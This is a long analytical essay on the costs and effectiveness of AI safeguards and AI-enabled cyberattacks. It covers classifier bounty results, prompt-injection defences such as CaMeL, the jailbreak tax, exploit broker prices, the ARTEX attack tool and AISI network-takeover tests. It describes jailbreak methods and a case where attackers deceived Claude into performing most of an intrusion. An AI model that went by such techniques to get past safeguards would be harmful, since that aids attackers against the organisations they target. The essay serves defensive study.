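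In other tasks, accuracy and robustness may not conflict. On handwritten digits, training against small changes raised accuracy under attack from 29 to 95 percent without lowering ordinary accuracy. In 2020, Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found that in four widely used image collections, pictures of different things nearly always differ by much more than the attacker in such tests is allowed to change. A classifier that is both accurate and robust could therefore exist for those collections, though the usual training methods had not produced one.

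TRADES, a training method that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, lets developers choose how much accuracy to give up for robustness. It separates the mistakes a classifier makes on unaltered inputs from those it makes only after a small change to the input, and the developer decides how heavily to penalise the second kind.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found a similar trade-off among 18 classifiers with ordinary training. On its fitted curve, raising accuracy from 60 to 80 percent cuts the size of the change an attacker has to make by about two-thirds. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) attributes the trade-off to shortcuts, such as recognising a cow by the grass behind it, and argues that models that learned causes instead could avoid it. The paper offers no measurements to support this and focuses more on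 changed conditions than on deliberate attacks.

### When robustness costs more than the attacks

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should not pay this price. Their simplest model assumes that every attack fools an ordinary classifier, that no attack adds to a robust classifier's errors, and that all mistakes cost the same. A robust classifier is then worth having only if

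z < p × A,

where z is the accuracy it gives up, p is the share of inputs that are attacks, and A is the ordinary classifier's accuracy. If A is 95 percent and 1 percent of inputs are attacks, the robust classifier must be at least 94.05 percent accurate.

The hardened CIFAR-10 classifier in the bottom row of the table still fails under attack more often than not, so it makes fewer mistakes overall than an unhardened one only if more than 23 percent of all pictures are attacks. For the smallest changes to the pictures, the threshold is about 3.6 percent.

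Raff and colleagues say that robust training can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. That range looks high, since a method that calculates ten trial alterations for each picture would need roughly eleven times as much, but even a smaller increase matters. Suppose a bank pays an extra $1 million for a robust model, which lowers accuracy from 95 to 94.5 percent, and 1 percent of its 10 million decisions are attacks. The robust model makes 45,000 fewer mistakes, so it is worth the extra money only if the average mistake costs more than $22. Raff and colleagues recommend that many companies first look for cheaper measures outside the model. For example, a company worried that someone will tamper with its training data can sign the files digitally.

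The best reply is that some mistakes do more harm than others. Raff and colleagues concede this, using the example of a bank loan. An ordinary borrower whom the model wrongly approves may still repay, or the bank can sue, while a fraudster may have moved the money abroad. If one picture in a thousand were an attack, the hardened classifier in the bottom row would be worth using once a successful attack did about 300 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. The share of attacks can also rise, because a fraud filter that fails every time will attract more fraud.

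Both replies are stronger for a chatbot that could help somebody make a biological weapon, where attacks are very rare and one success could be catastrophic. Chatbot developers can also put a separate filter around the model, an option the CIFAR-10 comparison leaves out. The filter doesn't affect the model's accuracy, but it leads to more refused requests and uses more computing.

### Anthropic's filters in 2025

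In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how well such filters resist attack and how much they add to computing and refused requests. The team, most of them at Anthropic, wrote a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It permitted explaining school chemistry, for example, but not how to buy restricted chemicals. A language model used the list to generate harmless and harmful conversations, and the team trained two filters on them. One filter reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it mid-sentence.

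Anthropic then invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They had to get it to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Anthropic estimated from usage logs that the attackers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

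None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. By a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report contained answers to more than five. Many of the better results exploited the marking scheme rather than the filters, for instance with very long answers that gained points through volume. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it worked because a programming error let some text through after the filter had flagged it.

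Attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours without success, and Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 an hour. The rule that FAR.AI used for its price floor suggests that attackers of similar skill and motivation would need at least 1,570 hours on average to succeed. The prototype achieved this resistance by refusing about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, a rate no company could impose on its customers.

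Sharma and colleagues therefore built a second system with smaller filters, more examples of harmless content and different thresholds. It covered only chemical weapons.

| | Prototype | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | About 183 people | Automated attacks only |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Blocked 95% of attacks, against 14% without filters |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without filters |
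| Added computing | More than the second system | 23.7% |

The system that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate did not undergo the thousands of hours of attacks that the paper's abstract also reports. A system built by the newer method to cover the prototype's wider range of subjects refused about 1.74 percent of traffic. The 0.38 figure is also uncertain, because it corresponds to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

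### A cheaper filter in 2026

Further testing revealed attacks in which the prompt and the answer each looked harmless to the filter that read only that part. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic fixed this weakness and then reduced the computing the defence needed.

They first replaced the two filters with one that reads the answer together with the prompt. It resisted attacks better but took 50 percent more computing. They then put a smaller filter in front of it to screen all traffic and pass on anything suspicious, about 10 percent of the total. The smaller filter can raise many false alarms because it passes conversations on instead of refusing them.

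The final version screens traffic with a probe, a simple formula that looks for signs of harm in the numbers the protected model already calculates as it writes. The probe adds almost no computing and sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to the larger filter. Because it has access to the model's internal workings, it also doesn't meet one premise of Ball and colleagues' theorem about weak filters.

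In the table, an attack counts as a serious weakness if it got the protected model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing (two-filter design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One combined filter | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
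| Small filter, then large | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then filter | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report a fortyfold reduction in added computing relative to the combined filter. Relative to the two-filter design, which needs less computing than the combined filter, the reduction is about 29-fold. If the two-filter design added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run a model, as the 2025 system did, the final version would add about 0.8 percent.

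The paper also compares the final refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 2025 rate of 0.38 percent. A fairer comparison is in its table, where refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073 to 0.05 percent. The two middle designs refused fewer requests than the final one.

The evidence that the final system is also the hardest to break is weaker. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, but the comparison with the other systems depends on very few successful attacks. If the final system were only as secure as the two-filter design, 198,000 attempts would uncover 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, but one or none about 12 percent of the time. Bounty hunters are also not the strongest attackers. They found no universal jailbreak for the third system in the table either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated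 tools.

### What the refusal rates mean for customers

For a service with many users, a small difference in refusal rate can mean many more refused requests. The table's figures are based on an assumed 10 million harmless requests a day. They count every refusal the filters add as false, although some of those refusals stopped real attacks.

| Refusal rate | System | Harmless requests blocked each day |
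|---|---|---|
| 44% | 2025 prototype | 4,400,000 |
| 1.74% | Improved 2025 method, wider range of subjects | 174,000 |
| 0.38% | 2025 system for chemical weapons | 38,000 |
| 0.073% | Two-filter design, as measured in 2026 | 7,300 |
| 0.05% | Final 2026 system | 5,000 |

If every blocked request comes from a different person, even the final system turns away 5,000 people a day. Suppose the same service receives one dangerous request a day and the filter stops 95 percent of them. By the kind of calculation Raff and colleagues use, the final system is then worth having if stopping one dangerous request matters more than answering about 5,300 harmless ones. For the prototype, the figure is about 4.6 million. Most people would accept refusing 5,300 harmless requests to stop one that risked an epidemic, but not to stop one for a fireworks recipe.

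The burden also falls unevenly. Sharma and colleagues found that their filters refused chemistry questions more often than other requests. If all 5,000 refusals fell on the 1 percent of requests that concern chemistry and biology, one in twenty of those requests would be refused. A student might use a textbook instead, while a vaccine laboratory might switch to another company's model.

A developer should also be careful about banning accounts based on such a filter. With ten attacks a day, the filter would flag about 5,010 requests, of which fewer than ten would be attacks, so almost everyone the company banned would be innocent.

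### Agents that limit what they do with untrusted text

A defence against prompt injection can limit what an attack could achieve, rather than having to recognise the attack as a filter does. CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, does this by dividing an agent's work between two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. The second reads the untrusted material and can extract facts from it, but cannot act.

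Suppose a user asks the agent to send a document to the address in some meeting notes. A hidden instruction in the notes to delete the user's files has no effect, because the program contains no step that deletes files. But an attacker could still change the address. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains, the system therefore labels each piece of data by its origin and checks those labels against rules before every action. It can refuse to send a confidential document to an address that came from an untrusted source.

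CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a set of tasks such as handling email and bank payments. An agent with CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, so the defence reduced the number of completed tasks by about one-twelfth. An agent that must plan before it reads has particular trouble with requests such as "do whatever this email asks", because the steps are in the email.

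In return, the user gets a guarantee rather than a measured success rate, but it covers only what the agent does with its tools. If the notes contain a lie, the agent may still repeat it in a summary. The guarantee also depends on the rules and on the software that enforces them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that the restricted form of Python used for the plans still has features that make strong guarantees difficult, and recommends a simpler language built for the purpose.

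*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a later paper on injections that spread from one agent to another, reports that CaMeL is much more secure on AgentDojo than three lighter defences, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. The three are giving the agent fewer tools, marking untrusted text as untrusted, and repeating the user's request after it. If the rules often stop the agent to ask for approval, its user may soon approve everything without reading it, a problem that Lampson would have expected and that a test of this kind may miss.

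### Abilities withheld from the public

Developers sometimes consider an ability too dangerous to offer to everyone. The public version of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities at first and that it planned to widen access later.

These refusals are deliberate, so a developer may not count them as false refusals. But they withhold the same help from a criminal and from a hospital security team that wants to test its own network before the criminal does. A company could therefore report a very low false-refusal rate while its model refuses security professionals the help they would find most useful.

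Checking who customers are helps a developer refuse fewer legitimate requests, because it no longer has to tell defenders from attackers by the wording of their questions. But the checks take time, and a small firm or a volunteer who maintains free software may find them harder to pass than a bank would. Attackers also gain a reason to steal approved customers' accounts.

The restriction protects the public less once another developer offers a comparable model with weaker safeguards, but the careful developer's honest customers still go without the restricted ability.

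### What a jailbreak costs the attacker in quality

Safeguards can also reduce the value of what a successful attacker gets. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, asked whether jailbroken models give good answers. Since few people can judge instructions for a bomb, they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and then jailbroke them. They defined the tax as

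(B − J) / B,

where B is the model's accuracy without the added refusals and J is its accuracy on the questions it answers after the jailbreak.

A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights normally solved 93.9 percent of the school problems. The most damaging jailbreak cut its accuracy by 91 percent, to about 8 percent. Other jailbreaks caused almost no loss, and those that worked most often did not consistently produce better or worse answers. An attacker who can compare several jailbreaks can therefore avoid most of the loss. Nikolić and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safeguards by rewording mathematical problems to look as if they were about crimes, and found accuracy losses of up to 26 percent.

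Better filters can force attackers to use more elaborate disguises, which further reduce the model's capability. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of hard science questions, using two attacks of the kind that had evaded Anthropic's earlier filters. The model normally got 74.2 percent right, but only 49 percent under one attack and 32.3 percent under the other.

More capable models seem to lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models with five sets of questions, mostly about biology. The jailbreaks reduced accuracy by an average of 33.1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 7.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort. Most of the loss for Opus came from questions about planning DNA cloning, on which its accuracy fell from 97.0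 to 73.2 percent. Its average loss on the other four sets was about 3.5 percent.

Nikolić and colleagues had earlier found no such improvement in Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. The results may differ because the studies used different attacks. Nineteen of Zhu and colleagues' jailbreaks encoded the request, and more capable models are better at reading encoded text. The most damaging attacks in Nikolić and colleagues' study used another model to reword the prompt, and even a more capable model cannot recover information lost in the rewording. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also tested only Anthropic's models.

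Most of the 28 jailbreaks cannot get past Anthropic's current filters, so the average is a poor guide to the attacks that matter most. In a test with 25 harmful biology prompts, the AI Security Institute's boundary point jailbreaking evaded the filters 92 to 100 percent of the time on three protected models. It reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2 percent at the highest reasoning effort. The next best attack evaded the filters up to 84 percent of the time and reduced accuracy by 10 to 14 percent.

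Jailbreaks still reduce a model's performance on longer tasks. Zhu and colleagues tested a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training as an agent doing biology research, and nine jailbreaks lowered its scores by an average of 40 percent. They call this result preliminary, partly because they adapted the jailbreaks to the task in only one way and a skilled attacker might do better. They advise developers not to rely on this loss of performance when arguing that a model is safe.

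Even a small tax can matter if a project needs many correct answers in a row. Suppose it needs ten, the model is normally right 95 percent of the time, and the attacker cannot recognise a mistake. Without a tax, all ten answers are right about 60 percent of the time. A tax of 7.7 percent reduces this to 27 percent, and a tax of 33.1 percent to about 1 percent. An attacker with some training in the subject could catch many of the mistakes and ask again, so the tax gives the most protection against novices.

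## How real attackers choose targets, and how AI changes their costs

A criminal who finds one target too hard to attack may give up or try another. Liz Kendall, a British minister, wrote to business leaders in April 2026 that "attackers go where defences are weakest," according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. If she is right, a company that improves its security mostly diverts the attack to somebody else, and the public gains little from the spending. Economists have tested this idea on car theft.

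### Hidden trackers and visible locks

Lojack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car so that the police can trace the car after a theft. Thieves cannot see which cars have one, so installing it does not make a thief less likely to choose that car. A visible steering lock makes the car a less likely target, but the thief may take the next car on the street instead.

Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, tested whether hidden protection helps everyone by studying Lojack, a hidden car tracker. The service started in Massachusetts in 1986, reached South Florida in 1988 and covered 12 markets by the end of 1994. This gradual spread let them compare changes in car theft in cities with and without it. They estimated that every three trackers fitted in a large city prevented one theft a year. Other crime barely changed, which suggests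 that thieves did not switch to burglary and that a general fall in crime was not the cause.

NBER's research summary *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* reports that car theft fell by 50 percent in Boston, 35 percent in Newark and almost 20 percent in Los Angeles and Long Beach after Lojack arrived. These are before-and-after figures, so they include the effects of anything else that changed in those years.

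A few trackers can worry a professional thief because the chance of stealing a car that has one grows with each theft. If 2 percent of cars have trackers, a thief has a 98 percent chance of avoiding them when stealing one car, but only a 13 percent chance when stealing 100. But owners have little reason to buy a tracker for their neighbours' sake. Ayres and Levitt found that in high-crime areas the benefit to society of one more tracker was 15 times its cost, while the person who paid for it got less than a tenth of that benefit.

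The effect depends on thieves not knowing which cars to avoid. In Mexico, Ford fitted Lojack to particular models, and thieves knew which ones. Thefts of those models fell by about half in the states where the service operated, but some of the crime moved to states without it.

A chatbot's refusal works more like a steering lock, since the user sees it at once and can try somewhere else. Monitoring that flags an account without telling its owner is more like Lojack, the hidden car tracker, and so is a decoy server that looks real. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* reports that Amazon's decoys recorded AI agents searching for targets for about a month in the autumn of 2026. These hidden defenses are probably a weaker deterrent than Lojack, because Lojack led police to a thief nearby, while an attacker abroad who runs into a decoy may lose only an account.

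### Why attackers ignore most weak systems

Most people who choose poor passwords and put off updates come to no harm in a given year. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, thought this hard to square with the usual advice that attackers will find the weakest point in any defence. Their explanation was that an internet criminal who attacks a whole population at once needs the attack to be profitable on average, not just against a few victims.

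Their example is a bank customer whose password is the name of the family dog. Anyone who knows the name can empty the account, but learning a million dogs' names would cost far more than the information is worth. Suppose it costs $2 to find each name, one customer in 1,000 uses it as a password, and a thief can take $500 from each of those accounts. An attack on a million customers costs $2 million and brings in $500,000. The 1,000 careless customers are safe because the thief cannot tell them from the other 999,000.

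Kendall's rule therefore needs a correction. Attackers go where they expect the most profit, which may be a well-defended bank rather than a florist with no defences. Careful customers also protect careless ones by making the search for victims unprofitable.

The argument doesn't apply to anyone an attacker has singled out, such as a woman whose former husband knows the dog's name, or an AI laboratory whose weights a foreign state wants. It also assumes that searching stays expensive. If an AI agent could find each name for 10 cents, the attack on the million customers would cost $100,000 and make a profit of $400,000, even if the customers and the bank were as careful as before. With these figures, the attack becomes profitable once finding a name costs less than 50 cents.

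Richard Horne, who runs Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks AI lets attackers find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a far greater scale, though it has not created new kinds of attack. Professional Security reports his view in *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*.

### What brokers pay for unknown flaws

Some attackers buy working attacks from brokers. The brokers pay for attacks that use a zero-day, which is a flaw the product's maker doesn't know about, and sell them to governments and spyware companies. The price looks like a market measure of what it costs to break into a phone.

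Brokers used to keep their prices secret. According to Security Affairs' *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods*, the broker Zerodium published its price list in November 2015. The later figures in the table come from The Hacker News, SecurityWeek and ForkLog.

| Date | Broker | Highest public offer |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2015 | Zerodium | $1 million, in a contest for iPhone attacks |
| 2016, before a new iPhone system came out | Zerodium | $500,000, iPhone |
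| 2016, after it came out | Zerodium | $1.5 million, iPhone |
| 2023 | Zerodium | $2.5 million |
| 2023 | Crowdfense | $3 million |
| 2023 | Operation Zero | $20 million |
| 2024 onwards | Crowdfense | $7 million for iPhone, $5 million for Android |

SecurityWeek attributes the high prices partly to better defences, because one flaw is now rarely enough to take over a phone and sellers have to combine several. This is plausible, but demand also affects prices. Zerodium's offer halved within a year of the contest, although iPhones had surely not become half as hard to break. A broker that has just bought an attack may have less need for another. ForkLog gives more weight to new brokers with more money, and to faster updates, which shorten the time an attack stays useful.

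Brokers' advertised prices are also weak evidence of what exploits sell for, because a broker can advertise $20 million and pay nothing if nobody meets its conditions. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) ranks eight kinds of evidence about prices and puts brokers' public lists sixth, below a single newspaper report with anonymous sources. It gives more weight to the $900,000 that the security firm Azimuth reportedly received for unlocking the iPhone of a dead gunman in San Bernardino.

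Operation Zero's purchases suggest that actual prices can be far below advertised ones. SecurityWeek reports that the American government imposed sanctions on the Russian broker in February 2026, after the broker had acquired eight zero-day attacks from an executive at an American defence contractor. Prosecutors said the executive, Peter Williams, received about $1.3 million in cryptocurrency, or roughly $160,000 for each attack. The eight may not have been complete attacks on phones, so the comparison with the advertised $20 million is rough. *What Is a Bug Worth?* cites the case as evidence of the gap between advertised and actual prices, and adds that middlemen usually keep 15 to 17 percent.

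Listed prices can also be too low. Operation Zero's chief executive said that his competitors had not updated their published prices and probably paid more.

Even a confirmed price does not give the cost of breaking into one person's phone. A state that pays $5 million for an attack and uses it on 500 people pays $10,000 per person. Attackers can also avoid phones. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* examined an old price list from a Chinese programme and found that flaws in edge devices, such as the firewalls and routers that connect a company to the internet, were much cheaper than flaws in the computers people work on. For a ransomware gang that only wants to get in, a stolen password works as well as a zero-day. The broker lists are therefore most useful for comparing products at a single date, and are a poor guide to what an attack on an ordinary company costs.

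### Which AI models attackers use

In November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free program that directs AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in networks. Its author released it in July for authorised security testing and removed it in October after criminals started using it, but copies still circulate. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so each user has to choose one, and these choices are some of the best evidence about whether attackers avoid well-guarded models.

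Attackers using ARTEX mostly chose Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the FBI attributes this to the models' ability, low price and lack of visible safeguards when the user describes the work as security testing. This fits the claim that safeguards push attackers toward other models. But the low price alone could explain the pattern, and the FBI could count only the copies of ARTEX that investigators had examined.

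Some attackers still use well-guarded models. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who combined ARTEX with agents running on Anthropic's Claude Code to attack South Korean banks, exposing the data of about 67,000 people. In November 2025, Anthropic had disclosed a more elaborate case, in which a group it believed had Chinese state sponsorship used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broke into a few. The group split the work into tasks that looked harmless and told Claude that it was helping a security company. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but its results included passwords that did not work, so people had to check them.

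That group could have downloaded a model with no working safeguards. It presumably chose to deceive Claude instead because Claude was better at the job. If so, attackers weigh a model's ability against the inconvenience of getting past its safeguards, and a safeguard drives them away only when another model is nearly as good.

Nobody can tell from such cases how many refused users go elsewhere. A developer can't track its customers after it bans them, and a person who gave up after a refusal leaves nothing for the police to find. Researchers could test this better by copying Ayres and Levitt's approach and checking whether misuse of other companies' models rises in the weeks after one developer tightens its safeguards.

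There is even less evidence on violence. Police in Las Vegas said that the man who blew up a Tesla truck outside a hotel in January 2025 had used ChatGPT in his planning. OpenAI replied that the answers contained information already available on the internet. The case shows that a violent person consulted a chatbot, but not that the chatbot made the attack more dangerous. We also can't infer much from one man about armed groups, which may have trained members and other sources of information.

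Reports can overstate how well ARTEX works. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that one attack on a backup service opened the way to more than 2,250 of its customers. IBTimes UK explains that the attackers tried to enter that many customers' accounts. The security firm Huntress found that they had compromised at least 162, about 7 percent of those they tried. In a separate campaign, a Chinese espionage group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and got into at least nine.

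Low success rates like these don't prevent large-scale attacks. If each attempt costs $1 and 7 percent succeed, each success costs about $14. Some attackers may pay less, because the agents Amazon observed were looking for other people's AI account keys, and stolen keys paid for more searching.

### What an AI-run attack costs

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured what a model can do when nobody stops it. Its test "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step takeover of a company network of about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

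Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and the model's performance was still improving near that limit, so an attacker with more money could probably succeed more often. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that network before.

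An expert who charges $200 an hour would cost $4,000 for 20 hours. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts is cheaper than the expert if each attempt costs less than $1,200, and one that succeeds in 6 of 10 is cheaper if each costs less than $2,400. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of an attempt with Opus 4.6, which did not finish the network, at roughly $85. An attempt with Mythos may cost several times more and still be well under these limits.

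These networks contained deliberate weaknesses and had no defenders, and the model started inside them. AISI therefore spent five months building a harder one, called Zero Energy, with separate sections for management and research, encrypted internal traffic and software that watches each computer for attacks. It did not plant a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. The results below, which AISI published in December 2026, are taken from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

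| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some newspapers reported this as the time the model needs, but the median time was about three times as long.

GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly completed The Last Ones, according to The Decoder. Zero Energy's better defences were enough to stop it every time, but not the model OpenAI released next. A company that had bought the same defences would have gained a few months against attackers with the newest models, and perhaps much longer against everyone else.

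Several features of the test made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, as well as a Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. An error in the network's router let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in, though they still had no passwords. No person or AI system responded to alarms. The test may also have understated the models' abilities, because AISI did not give them the best supporting software or let a person guide them. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's advice to treat the results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

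The most important limitation of the Zero Energy results is the lack of defenders. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's success at finding and exploiting flaws was 100 percent, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Success at avoiding detection barely changed, from 51 to 52 percent, so a company that watches its network has more of an advantage than those results imply. Irregular also saw no successful attack on its fully hardened targets. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of simulated networks published in June, had found that the leading systems were not yet reliable at complete attacks, but it came out before Astra.

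An outsider also has to get past the safeguards that AISI removed, which may cost more than the attack itself. Suppose a jailbreak for Astra costs $14,200, the minimum that FAR.AI's method gave for GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attack would then cost about $14,370, including the jailbreak. If the attacker could use the jailbreak for 100 attacks before OpenAI blocked it, each attack would cost about $310.

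Open-weight models remove that expense. AISI found that the best of them, GLM-5.2, matched leading closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier, a smaller gap than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, the testers usually needed only to ask again. On tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both always solved, DeepSeek's model cost 28 cents a task at list prices, compared with $12.50 for Claude. DeepSeek's model did much worse on long attacks, so the saving applies mainly to small jobs that an attacker repeats many times.

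If the gap stays at 4 to 7 months, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra in the first half of 2027. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports an official British forecast that this will happen in 2027. But the gap could widen again, because AISI measured it against models that came out before the large improvements of April 2026.

### Who gains when both sides can search

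Defenders can buy the same models as attackers, and they have some advantages. They own the source code, can test a product before selling it, and get access to new closed models before anyone can download an equivalent. UK AISI spent two weeks running several models against a copy of its own systems, and every model found something worth fixing. Two British government pilots used AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

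Anderson's example of Paddy and Brian, who both look for bugs in a program that has a million of them, can show what happens when both get faster. The table multiplies the hours of testing each can do in a year by the same factor and assumes Brian repairs every bug as soon as he finds it.

| Speed-up for both | Bugs Paddy finds in a year | Share of all bugs Brian repairs | Paddy's bugs that still work at the end |
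|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 times | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 times | 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 99.995% | 0.05 |

Cheaper searching helps Paddy at first, because he finds many more bugs while Brian is still far from finding them all. Once Brian can search almost the whole program, Paddy's discoveries stop working. People who expect AI to favour attackers and those who expect it to favour defenders could therefore both be right, about different years or different programs. A small, stable program may soon run out of bugs, but a large one that its developers change every week may never run out, since each change can add new ones.

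The calculation also assumes instant repairs, which is its least realistic part. Verizon's 2025 study of data breaches found that organisations had fully repaired only about 54 percent of the edge-device flaws it tracked, and took a median of 32 days. During that time, attackers can use a published repair to find the flaw. If they need 20 days to turn the repair into an attack, a company that installs it after 32 days is exposed for 12 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the same company is exposed for 31 days, and it would have to install the repair within 13 days to keep its exposure at 12.

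When defenders discover a flaw, they start a race to patch it before attackers exploit it. Folha de Pernambuco's *Chefe da NCSC do Reino Unido afirma que o país enfrentará ataques* reports that governments and companies had to install urgent updates after researchers using AI found two critical flaws in a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites.

Searching software for flaws does not help much against thieves who log in with a real password. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports the NCSC's finding that 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: an exposed application, a deceptive message, a misused valid account, or a remote access service. Better code would prevent some of these incidents, but employees would still give their passwords to convincing strangers, and AI lets attackers write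 to every employee with little effort.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours instead of days. Organisations have to respond to intrusions just as quickly. Some attackers using ARTEX went from choosing a target to controlling important accounts in under three hours. The program is noisy, so it might set off an alarm after 20 minutes, but staff would then have less than two hours and 40 minutes to act, possibly on a Sunday night. Old equipment that nobody can update or monitor is in the worst position, because AI makes it easier to attack but not easier to repair. The NCSC advises disconnecting it.
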